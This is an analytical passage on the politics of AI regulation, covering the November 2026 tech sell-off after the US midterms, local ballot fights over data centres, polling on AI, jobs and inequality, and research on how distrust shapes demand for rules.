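On 5 November 2026, two days after the election, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a loss of $2.5 trillion for the Nasdaq 100, a narrower index of large companies. KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, a CNN report, gives the same figure for the Composite.

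Investors were mainly worried about construction. Texas had elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on a temporary halt to new data centres. Curi cites research showing that the state accounts for 41% of the US capacity due in 2028. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of that year's new capacity at risk, and Curi reports that nearly two-thirds could face delays. Construction pauses don't involve testing models or reporting incidents, so the fall is very weak evidence of what safety rules would cost.

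It also came a day late, as most shares rose on 4 November, when investors already knew the result (The Straits Times, *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble*, 2026). The table combines the two days. NVIDIA's fall is from the first day (Gioino, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, 2026), and the Dow's is from the second (KSL).

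| Share or index | 4 November | 5 November | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +6.1% | −2.2% | +4% |
| Microsoft | +6.7% | −3.6% | +3% |
| Alphabet | +3.2% | −2.2% | +1% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +3.0% | −3.4% | −0.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% | −5.5% | −4% |
| NVIDIA | −3% | −9% | −12% |
| Semiconductor index | −3.1% | −12% | −15% |
| AMD (chipmaker) | +1% | −17% | −16% |

Three of the largest spenders on AI were worth more after both days than before the vote. Investors had at first reasoned that slower building would leave these companies with more cash and weaken their smaller competitors. The companies that lost value were those that sell them chips and computing capacity. A restriction can therefore reduce one AI company's expected profit and raise another's, so counting only the losses overstates the cost.

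Even the losers' share prices don't reveal how much damage a restriction would do. If nothing else changed, the fall would be:

fall in value = rise in the chance of a restriction × loss if it happens

A $2.5 trillion fall in share values could mean that investors saw an extra 25% chance of losing $10 trillion, or an extra 80% chance of losing about $3 trillion. They may also have been wrong about both the probability and the size of the loss. A share price reflects only the profits that owners expect, so it leaves out any accident a rule prevents and any money that customers or a data centre's neighbours keep.

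Other news was also moving prices. The chipmaker Qualcomm had just missed its earnings forecast, interest rates were high, and the Nasdaq had been falling since its record on 6 October. *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 had nearly recovered by 11 November. Shares then fell again. *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 was heading for its worst November since 2008 and attributed the decline to fears of AI regulation and high interest rates. On 4 December the Nasdaq closed 6% below its level a month earlier, but that day's fall followed reports of flat revenue at OpenAI.

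Lindblom's theory concerns what officials do after such a fall, and the early evidence is mixed. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, cites a prediction that the new Democratic governors will weigh voters' dislike of data centres against the economic benefits of building them. But on 11 November, less than a week after the sell-off, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the most senior Republican to support a nationwide moratorium. A senator risks little by taking such a position. Hinojosa's decisions in 2027 will be a better test, because Texas would bear much of the loss.

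### If AI paid for the state

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine suggest that dependence could eventually go much further, and they compare AI to oil. Most governments need their people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives rulers a practical reason to educate them and listen to them. A government funded mainly by oil revenue needs them less. If AI did most of the work and AI profits supplied most public revenue, Drago and Laine argue, governments and companies would lose much of their reason to invest in people.

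*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to institutions in general. Citizens can now strike, refuse to cooperate or withhold taxes, but these options lose force when the state no longer needs their work, cooperation or money. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each step, such as automating a government office, may look sensible on its own. Safety regulation would then be harder to pass, because the people who wanted protection would have little leverage and the industry they wanted to regulate would be funding the government.

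The main weakness of the argument is that voting doesn't depend on economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work but are politically powerful in most democracies. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that citizens' economic leverage has always backed elections, and nobody knows how well elections would work without it. The evidence on whether oil wealth weakens democracy is also disputed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that a country's existing institutions matter a great deal.

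The US federal government is far from depending on AI profits for its revenue. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 85% of federal revenue in 2025, and corporate income tax about 9%. AI would have to displace a large part of paid work before that changed much. A tax on AI profits could make the government dependent on them sooner, though, even if its purpose was to share the gains. A government that used such a tax to fund pensions or cash grants would have to cut them, or find other money, whenever a safety rule reduced the industry's profits.

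### Why companies depend on governments too

A company's threat to leave is strongest before it builds. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, in which a government offers good terms to attract a mine or a factory, then gains bargaining power once the company has invested. Data centres fit the pattern fairly well. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, about a third of it for the property and power infrastructure, which can't move. The owner could in principle move the chips, but other buildings with enough electricity are scarce. Curi reports that most US data centres due in 2027 are already under construction.

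Future projects are more mobile, and Mathis cites the possibility that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon will turn to states with fewer restrictions. This mobility helps them against limits on construction, but much less against a safety law that applies to any model offered to customers in a state or country, wherever the chips are. To escape such a law, a developer would have to give up its customers there. Few could afford to leave the whole US market, so a federal rule should be harder to escape than a state one.

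*Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) compares the two countries' bank rescues in 2008. Both governments badly needed their banks and wanted healthy ones to join the rescue along with the failing ones, but only the American government had enough leverage over the strongest banks. HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain and could refuse the British plan. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo depended on the American market and its regulators, and they accepted capital that they said they did not need.

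The leading American AI companies are closer to JPMorgan's position than to HSBC's. They need US customers, electricity, permits and government contracts, and Washington has shown it will act even against specific models. Smaller governments have less leverage. If a developer withheld a new model from a country of five million people, it would lose few sales, but the country's businesses might lose a tool they rely on.

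## How resentment of concentrated gains becomes political pressure

A government that depends on an industry's investment may still act against that industry if enough voters are angry. Unequal gains from AI can create that pressure only if voters notice who is gaining, think the distribution is unfair, blame the AI industry for it, consider the issue when they vote, and find a candidate who offers to act.

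| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Notice who gains | Much of the gain is in share prices and chip profits, which most households never see |
| Judge it unfair | Voters think the winners earned it, or expect a share themselves |
| Blame the AI industry | They blame employers, power companies or the government |
| Weigh it when voting | Prices or immigration matter more to them |
| Find a candidate who will act | The parties sound alike, or the candidate promises something else |

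If, hypothetically, seven voters in ten got through each step, only about one in six would get through all five. A large majority in a poll can shrink in this way to a small number of votes. The order can also vary, because a candidate may be the first to tell voters who is gaining and whom to blame.

### Why business does worse when voters pay attention

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2010) concluded in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, that business influence over an issue shrinks as voters come to care more about it. The book examines the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, a subject most voters ignore. On such subjects, officials defer to managers, who know the details, and leave decisions to expert committees that companies have helped to fill. Once many voters care, politicians can lose votes by deferring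 to managers.

Public attention is limited, however, and Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that voters can discipline governments on only a few issues and that weaker groups win mainly by drawing media coverage to their own issues. Companies have also learned to fight in public. Swiss business associations lost votes on executive pay and immigration, but they united against a proposed inheritance tax, presented it as a killer of small and medium-sized firms, and helped turn voters against it. Public attention therefore improves the odds for an industry's opponents but doesn't guarantee that they win.

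People can also turn against one part of business and not another. After the financial crisis, Hungary's government imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks while keeping its deals with German carmakers, whose factories were central to its plans for growth. Voters who are angry about AI might likewise punish data centre owners and leave model developers alone.

Even if AI becomes a leading political issue, the public may pay almost no attention to the details of a safety law, such as which models it covers or who sees the test results. The amendments that Anthropic obtained to SB 1047 were details of this kind.

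### The bank-scandal experiment

Salience and defeats for business may both result from something else, such as a financial crisis, so it helps to test the effect of news coverage alone. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee did this with panel surveys in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States during 2020. They first recorded the political views of 27,673 people. About 17,500 of them returned for the first experiment, in which each read one randomly assigned mock news article.

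The control article described ordinary business at a non-bank company, such as Office Depot in the United States. Five other versions described a real bank scandal, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its customers. One gave only the facts. The other four each added comments from a left-wing party, comments from a right-wing party, an account of the banks' hold over their regulators, or a victim's story. Readers then responded to six statements, including one that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more support for regulation.

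Every scandal article raised support by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or 13% to 17% of a standard deviation. An average rise of 0.10 is the same as if one reader in ten moved up a full point and nobody else moved. A favourable article about a bank had no significant effect.

Culpepper and colleagues repeated the test between August and October 2020 with different banks and scandals, and the effect fell to 0.06. The first round found significant effects in Australia, France, Germany and the United States, and the second found them in Australia, France and the United Kingdom. Neither round found one in Switzerland. The researchers suggest that the Swiss trust their large banks more because banking matters so much to their economy, which would fit the argument about economic dependence. But the first-round differences between countries could be due to chance, so this explanation is a guess.

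The project also found that the articles affected readers' views through anger, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results. This finding is less secure than the main one because the researchers could randomly assign which article people read, but not how angry they felt.

These articles described misconduct, and reading them made people want stricter rules. An AI company that simply becomes very rich may not provoke the same reaction. The researchers also measured opinions shortly after people had read one article, and didn't measure votes.

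A scandal can fail to change policy if voters disagree about what it means. Prospect describes Culpepper and Lee's example of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Republicans and Democrats interpreted the collapse differently, and the chance to tighten crypto rules was lost. But in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), Culpepper and Lee argue that scandals can often mobilise the public against big business even when politics is polarised.

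### What Americans think about AI's winners and losers

The most direct evidence on whether voters object to who gains from AI comes from Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that 55% agreed that technology companies "should not be able to make unlimited profits from AI" and should pay for the American jobs it eliminates. Nearly twice as many chose this statement as chose one that would let companies profit as much as the free market allows. Distrust exceeded trust by 20 points for the message that AI will create productivity "that benefits everyone." These answers probably come from the June survey of more than 6,000 people mentioned earlier, since Gizmodo gives AI the same ranking among voters' issues.

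The 55% is hard to interpret because the statement joins a limit on profits to liability for lost jobs, and a respondent might have wanted only one of them. Another question asked people to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies to innovate. Nearly 60% chose help for workers, including half of Trump voters. But the question described the incentives as worthwhile even if companies profited while eliminating US jobs, which probably made them less appealing. Blue Rose also found that 64% thought things in America were "rigged for the elite", but that belief concerns the whole country, and many people may have held it before they had heard of AI chatbots.

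Three other polls asked about jobs and regulation: Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). A dash marks a detail missing from the published results.

| Poll | Fieldwork in 2026 | US sample | Question | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
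| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February to 20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | "Too little": 65% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19 to 23 March | 1,397 adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | Not enough: 74% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19 to 23 March | 1,397 adults | How will AI affect the number of job opportunities? | Decrease: 70% |
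| Gallup | – | – | How will AI affect the number of US jobs over ten years? | Reduce: 79% |

Public opinion of AI has worsened quickly. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In Gallup's surveys, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, and it reached 47% among adults under 30.

People worry more about AI's effect on the labour market than about their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. Annenberg's figure was 41%, but its question covered reduced hours as well as job loss. Worry about the wider labour market can still affect elections, because voters often judge a government by the national economy as well as by their own finances.

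### Job fears and the belief that the system is rigged

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) examined whether people who expect AI to damage employment also think politics is unfair. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Only the British survey asked whether the economic and political system is rigged in favour of the rich and powerful. Google DeepMind supported the research, and Jacobs is affiliated with both Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

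Among 1,493 British respondents, those who expected AI to harm the number and quality of jobs in their industry were more likely to think the system was rigged. Each one-standard-deviation increase in expected harm was associated with an increase of 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations in that belief. The link was weakest among people who valued work mainly for its community and strongest among those who valued it for status.

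British respondents who thought AI would replace them within ten years were hardly more likely than others to call the system rigged. Across the four countries, people who expected to be replaced had milder views of AI's effect on national politics. Jacobs points out that many of these people still think AI will be good for jobs in their industry. Among those who expected to be replaced, 54% of people motivated by status thought so, compared with 23% of people who worked mainly for pay. Some may imagine that AI will take over their present tasks and leave them with better ones.

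A worker's exposure to AI is therefore a poor predictor of that worker's anger. Expecting AI to harm one's whole industry seems to matter more, although the survey can't show whether that expectation causes the anger or results from it. People who already think the system is rigged may expect the worst from AI. Those who expected harm to their industry also tended to favour economic redistribution, but they were no more likely to support right-wing populist parties. None of the study's political measures concerned AI safety rules.

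### The fight over data centres

Opposition to data centres is the clearest case of anger about AI turning into votes. In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity rates in Georgia after a campaign about power bills. However, no exit polls from that month's state elections showed whether people had voted with data centres in mind (Fortune, 2025).

Data centres can raise household electricity bills. A utility may build power lines and plants for them and recover the cost from all its customers, and the extra demand can push up prices when electricity is scarce. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that set how much power plants are paid to be available. The price for most of the region rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent monitor attributed about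 $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 auction's $14.7 billion cost to data centres.

Growth in demand can also lower bills, because a utility can spread the fixed cost of its network over more sales. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that prices had tended to rise less in states with faster-growing demand in the preceding years. Voters who blame data centres for their bills may therefore be right in only some states.

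Taxpayers bear some of the cost too. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, found that ten states each lose over $100 million a year to data-centre tax breaks, and that Texas and Virginia each lose over $1 billion. Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict the tax breaks, but only eight states passed one.

Opponents of data centres who could not get what they wanted from state governments turned to local ballots. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, describes communities doing this after Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave themselves a say over tax incentives. In June 2026 Monterey Park, California, became the first US city to ban data centres by public vote. Governing reported that 86% of the votes counted by the next day were in favour, and that only another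 ballot measure can undo the ban.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Curi's early count, based on initial returns while some places were still counting, included only proposals to restrict development, about two dozen of which appeared to have passed. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) later counted every contest that opponents of data centres had won. In 27 of those 40, voters approved measures that limited or opposed development, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13, they presumably rejected proposals that would have helped development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

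These places are not a representative sample of the country. Ohio alone accounted for 11 of the 17 full and partial bans, and a measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have already organised. Black environmental organisers had been fighting this battle for years, Mahoney (2026) notes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. A data centre's neighbours are also a small group with a lot at stake, so they can organise more easily than the millions of people a safety rule would protect.

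The Texas governor's race took the conflict to a much larger electorate. Gina Hinojosa promised to keep a moratorium on data centre construction in place until the state legislature dealt with the effects on water, electricity, air and property rights, in a session that ends in mid-2027. Her list did not include what the AI models in the data centres can do. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also ended long Republican control of the governorship in Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

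### How much AI mattered to voters

Surveys of people who voted in November seem to contradict one another. The CBS News exit poll (2026) found that big majorities opposed building data centres in their community. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority also told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them. But Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1% (quoted in Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

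Both results can be right, because a voter can call several issues "top" but have only one main reason for choosing a candidate, and Cygnal probably measured the main reason. Someone who was angry about a data centre might also have chosen the cost of living from a list of reasons. If 1% of voters did decide mainly on AI, and split 80 to 20 instead of evenly, they would have changed the margin by 0.6 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race.

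An issue needs much less salience to decide a ballot measure than to decide a candidate election. A voter who ignores AI when choosing a governor can still vote against a data centre when that is the only question on the ballot. Opponents could therefore win 40 of 41 local contests even if AI changed few votes for candidates. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

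Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates. In the Annenberg survey, 24% said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about as well as Donald Trump, the highest share among eight policy areas. By November, Hart Research's exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). However, the advocacy group Climate Power released that poll, and a party having a very good year will probably lead on many issues.

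Some of the campaigning did concern safety law. Curi reports that Democratic groups ran advertisements in swing districts attacking Republican incumbents for supporting a 2025 measure that would have blocked state AI laws, and that challengers beat incumbents in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) makes a broader claim in its title. As with super PAC spending, the national swing to the Democrats could account for these victories. A better test would be whether the swing was larger near proposed data centres than in similar places without them.

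### Is distribution the cause?

People may dislike the AI industry for reasons unrelated to who gets its profits. Candidates often appeal to several reasons at once, which makes the reasons hard to separate. In a victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked Silicon Valley's "titans", who he said warn that their technology could cause human extinction while they "dig bunkers for themselves". A voter who cheered might have resented their wealth, disliked them personally, or feared extinction.

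Power bills have the best direct support as an explanation for opposition to AI data centres. In Quinnipiac's poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Annenberg found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Among people who took a side, opposition was close to 70% in both polls. Of the opponents in Quinnipiac's poll, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. But Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, not unfair profits, so the poll did not measure how much fairness mattered. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about land use and local control.

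People who complain about higher electricity bills may be objecting to how gains are distributed, if they resent paying for someone else's profits. Researchers could test this by comparing reactions to the same increase when a data centre causes it and when a storm does. If people are equally angry in both cases, the money matters to them more than who benefits.

Fear of job loss would not disappear if AI's profits were shared equally. Jacobs asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their job, and 20% refused even 120% of their current salary. For these people, work provides something that income does not replace. The offer was hypothetical, though, and some may have been counting on future pay rises.

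Dislike of technology executives is older than the AI boom. Mills reports that Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily linked voters' frustration to longstanding distrust of large technology companies, especially social media platforms. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters ask who would benefit from a changing economy, but thought their anger had no single cause. They felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. A fairer division of profits might do little to ease that feeling.

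Fear of catastrophe is harder to assess from these polls, but many people want regulation without feeling that AI has wronged them. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The optimists may worry about accidents or misuse, or may think that any powerful technology needs rules.

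An experiment could separate these causes better than another opinion poll. Researchers could describe the same proposed data centre to randomly chosen groups and vary one fact at a time: whether household bills rise, whether local employers plan layoffs, whether a famous billionaire owns it, whether its models have passed safety tests, and whether distant shareholders get all the profits or residents get a share. If the division of profits matters in its own right, sharing them with residents should reduce opposition even when bills and jobs stay the same.

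Researchers could then use local election returns to test whether the same causes operate outside a survey. They could compare support for the November measures between towns where bills rose sharply and towns where they did not, and between places that gave developers large tax breaks and places that did not. In either kind of study, they should also ask separately about a law requiring developers to test their models.

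## Inequality, distrust and the demand for rules

Voters who resent the AI industry's profits may still not want the government to regulate it. Someone who thinks companies and officials are equally dishonest might want strict rules for that reason, or might think rules are pointless. The effect of unequal gains on safety regulation therefore depends partly on whether inequality lowers trust in institutions and on what distrustful people ask for.

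### Does inequality lower trust?

Around 60% of people in Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands say that most others can be trusted, compared with around 10% in Brazil, the Philippines and Turkey. Rothstein and Uslaner (2006) argue in *All for All* that inequality explains much of this difference. Across 43 countries in the 1990s, income inequality accounted for 39% of the variation in trust. Another measure of inequality, available for 32 countries, accounted for 58%. They estimate that moving from Belgium's low inequality to South Africa's very high inequality lowers trust by 23%, roughly the gap between Bulgaria or South Korea and the Netherlands or Canada.

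Equal countries differ from unequal ones in many other ways, though. Rothstein and Uslaner found that trust was also higher in Protestant countries and lower in countries that had been communist or had been through a civil war. The Nordic countries had independent farmers and fairly honest civil services before they had welfare states, so it is hard to say which of these made their people trusting. Rothstein and Uslaner concluded from a system of equations that inequality affects trust and not the reverse, but that result depends on assumptions about which factors influence only one of the two.

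Rothstein and Uslaner's comparison within the United States shows how much confounding can matter. In a 1992 survey, 21% of people who received only means-tested benefits, such as welfare, trusted others, compared with 49% of people who received no benefits. After Rothstein and Uslaner controlled for education, race, optimism and other differences, recipients were only 9% less likely to trust. A sample of 43 countries leaves much less room for such adjustments.

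Following the same places over time removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as religious history. Rothstein and Uslaner report that inequality accounted for 59% of the variation in American trust between 1960 and 2002. But inequality rose and trust fell over that period, so anything else that changed steadily would also have correlated closely with trust. *Inequality and Trust* (Barone and Mocetti, 2016) used data on many countries over time and found that rising inequality lowered trust in developed countries, which makes the link more credible.

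These studies measure trust in other people, but regulation depends more on trust in institutions. The two can diverge. In Rothstein and Uslaner's model, for example, effective government did not make citizens trust one another more.

*How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) provides more direct evidence about trust in government. In 2011 and 2012, 3,741 Americans recruited online completed its survey. A randomly chosen group saw where their household stood in the income distribution and what it would have earned if all incomes had grown equally since 1980. They also saw information about top tax rates and the estate tax, a federal tax on very large inheritances. Among those not shown this information, 15.8% trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. The information lowered that share by 2.9 percentage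 points.

Kuziemko and colleagues think some people blamed the government for letting inequality grow so large. In *What Do Americans Think Should Be Done About Inequality?*, a short article about the research, they suggest that rising inequality may have caused part of the long decline in Americans' trust in government, though they leave that for others to test. Their experiment shows only the immediate effect of learning about inequality. They surveyed 145 participants again a month later, but that was too few to tell whether the fall in trust had lasted.

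### Why distrustful people might want more regulation

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) offers a model of why people in countries with bad governments often want more government. In the model, people first choose whether to be civic, which means treating strangers decently, and then whether to start a business. Each business produces something worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Civic owners harm nobody, but uncivic owners impose damage e on everyone else, for example by polluting. Because e is greater than 1, the damage always outweighs what the business produces. The share of people who are civic is α.

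People then vote on whether new businesses should need official permission. Officials come from the same population as everyone else and can't tell civic applicants from uncivic ones. Civic officials refuse everybody because they fear the damage, while uncivic officials sell permits. Civic applicants won't pay bribes, and uncivic applicants pay if the business is worth more than the bribe. If an official asks for a bribe of b, a share 1 − b of uncivic applicants will pay it. The official's expected takings are therefore proportional to b(1 − b), which is highest when b is one half.

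Apart from a tiny productivity advantage that the model gives civic owners, the net benefit to society is:

Without regulation: A = ½ − (1 − α)e

With regulation: R = ½(1 − α)²(¾ − e)

The first formula is average output minus the damage from uncivic owners. Under regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability (1 − α)². Only the more productive half of those applicants can afford the bribe, and their average output is ¾. The table gives the results for e = 2.

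| Share of people who are civic | No regulation | Regulation by partly corrupt officials | No new businesses at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.30 | −0.01 | 0 |

With these numbers, people prefer regulation when fewer than about 73% of them are civic. Even if every official is corrupt, the bribes keep half of the harmful businesses from opening. A complete ban would be better still, so people in such a society want more control than they have, even though they know corrupt officials would exercise it.

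Regulation in turn makes people less civic. When officials sell permits, uncivic people do better because they can pay and collect bribes, so more people choose to be uncivic. Society can therefore settle into a stable state of either trust and few rules or distrust, corruption and many rules.

If the model applies to AI, people who think most developers are careless would want the government to restrict them, even if they expected the industry to influence the regulator. But that conclusion depends on corrupt officials still blocking some of the harm, as they do in the model, and this may not hold for AI. A captured regulator might approve every AI system and give the public false reassurance. Anyone who expected that would have no reason to want the regulator.

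### Evidence for the model

Aghion and colleagues find that, among 57 countries, distrust of other people accounts for about a third of the variation in the number of official steps needed to open a business. The relationship does not hold among the poorer countries. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to formerly communist countries that had removed controls quickly while their people remained distrustful.

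They also compared individuals within countries. People who distrusted major companies showed more support for the government taking more responsibility for providing for people, by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Support did not differ clearly between people who distrusted civil servants and those who trusted them. In a 2006 survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted their government were 3 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy was sometimes preferable to a market one. People who distrusted foreign companies were 8 percentage points more likely to say so.

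These differences are small and don't prove that distrust caused the demand for control. Someone who has had a hard life, for example, may distrust everybody and also want more help from the state. None of the questions was about preventing accidents. Still, the results count against the common assumption that people who distrust officials will oppose giving them more to do.

### When concern does not change policy preferences

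The inequality experiment gives some support to the idea that people can trust government less and still want more from it. People who saw the information wanted a slightly more active government, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, even as their trust fell. But their views on most specific policies hardly changed. The table shows how the group that saw no information answered, and how much seeing it changed the answers.

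| Answer | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10 points |
| Raise income tax on millionaires | 74.0% | +5 points |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69.0% | +3 points |
| Preferred average tax rate for the richest 1% | 30.2% | +0.9 points |
| Raise the estate tax | 17.1% | +36 points |

Support for raising the estate tax tripled because people had been badly wrong about who pays it. Less than 1% of people who die are subject to the tax, but when Kuziemko and colleagues later asked about this share, only 12% of those who had not seen the information chose the right answer. An AI safety law that covers only a few very large developers might similarly gain support once voters learned how few companies it applied to, though nobody has tested this.

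To find out whether distrust was holding back support for the other policies, Kuziemko and colleagues ran another experiment with 899 people. They asked half the participants questions meant to remind them of what they disliked about government, such as whether politicians work to enrich themselves and their largest donors. This cut the share who trusted the government by almost 6 points, from 12.5%. Support for food stamps, public housing and aid to the poor also fell, but support for the minimum wage did not change.

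Food stamps and public housing require the government to collect money and spend it well, whereas employers pay a minimum wage directly to workers. Kuziemko and colleagues also cite Sapienza and Zingales (2013), who found that people preferred fuel-efficiency standards for cars to a petrol tax with a rebate in large part because they didn't trust the government to pay the rebate.

This distinction could reconcile the model of regulation with Rothstein and Uslaner's more pessimistic argument. They describe a "social trap" in which unequal countries can't adopt the broad welfare programmes that would reduce inequality, because people don't trust the government to run them. Distrust may well block programmes that depend on officials spending money honestly while leaving support for rules on private companies intact.

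Like the minimum wage, an AI testing law would tell companies what to do, but compliance would be much harder to check. A worker can compare a payslip with the legal minimum, while the public would have to trust specialists to judge whether a model is safe.

The evidence that distrust reduces support for transfers is also limited. The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. The experiment only lowered trust, which was already very low, so it doesn't show that raising trust would raise support.

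### An experiment on AI rules in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what kind of AI regulation they wanted. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

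- whether the aim was to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation
- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international

Because a computer combined the features at random, proposals aimed at safety were, on average, the same in other respects as those aimed at innovation. Any difference in how often people chose the two kinds therefore shows the effect of the aim.

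People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was roughly four times as large as the preference for government over firms or for international over national rules. It was widest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and narrowest in India and China. In China it was not statistically significant.

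Lundgren and Tallberg did not mention any drawbacks of safety, such as higher prices or a long wait for a useful product. The 12 points show which aim people prefer when they aren't told of drawbacks to either, and opponents of an actual bill would certainly point them out. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check, although the results were much the same among those who passed.

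Before making the choices, respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.3 on a seven-point scale. People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points above those with low trust, after Lundgren and Tallberg allowed for age, education and other differences. Given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.3, so trust might matter a little, but the survey doesn't show that it does. By comparison, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points above those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

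The survey does not support the idea that distrust of companies creates the demand for AI rules. People who trusted technology firms were, if anything, slightly more likely to want AI regulated, the opposite of what one would expect from Aghion and colleagues' model. Lundgren and Tallberg treat this link as statistically insignificant. Some respondents may also have chosen high numbers on every scale, which would hide a real effect of distrust.

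Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear difference between left-leaning and right-leaning respondents in their support for AI regulation. They measured ideology by combining answers to three questions, one of them about income equality, so the score can't isolate the effect of that question. But if anger about inequality were the main source of support for AI rules, people on the left would probably want them noticeably more than people on the right.

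Politics may matter more when people judge an actual law. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Support for legal requirements for AI depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the EU's plan was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

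### Who would enforce the rules?

Many Americans want AI rules but doubt that their government can make them work. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 62% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and that 58% were more worried about regulation not going far enough than about it going too far. At least a fifth of adults must have given both answers, because the shares add up to 120%. The polls in which most Americans said the government had done too little about AI are consistent with this, since people can think a government has done too little without expecting it to do better.

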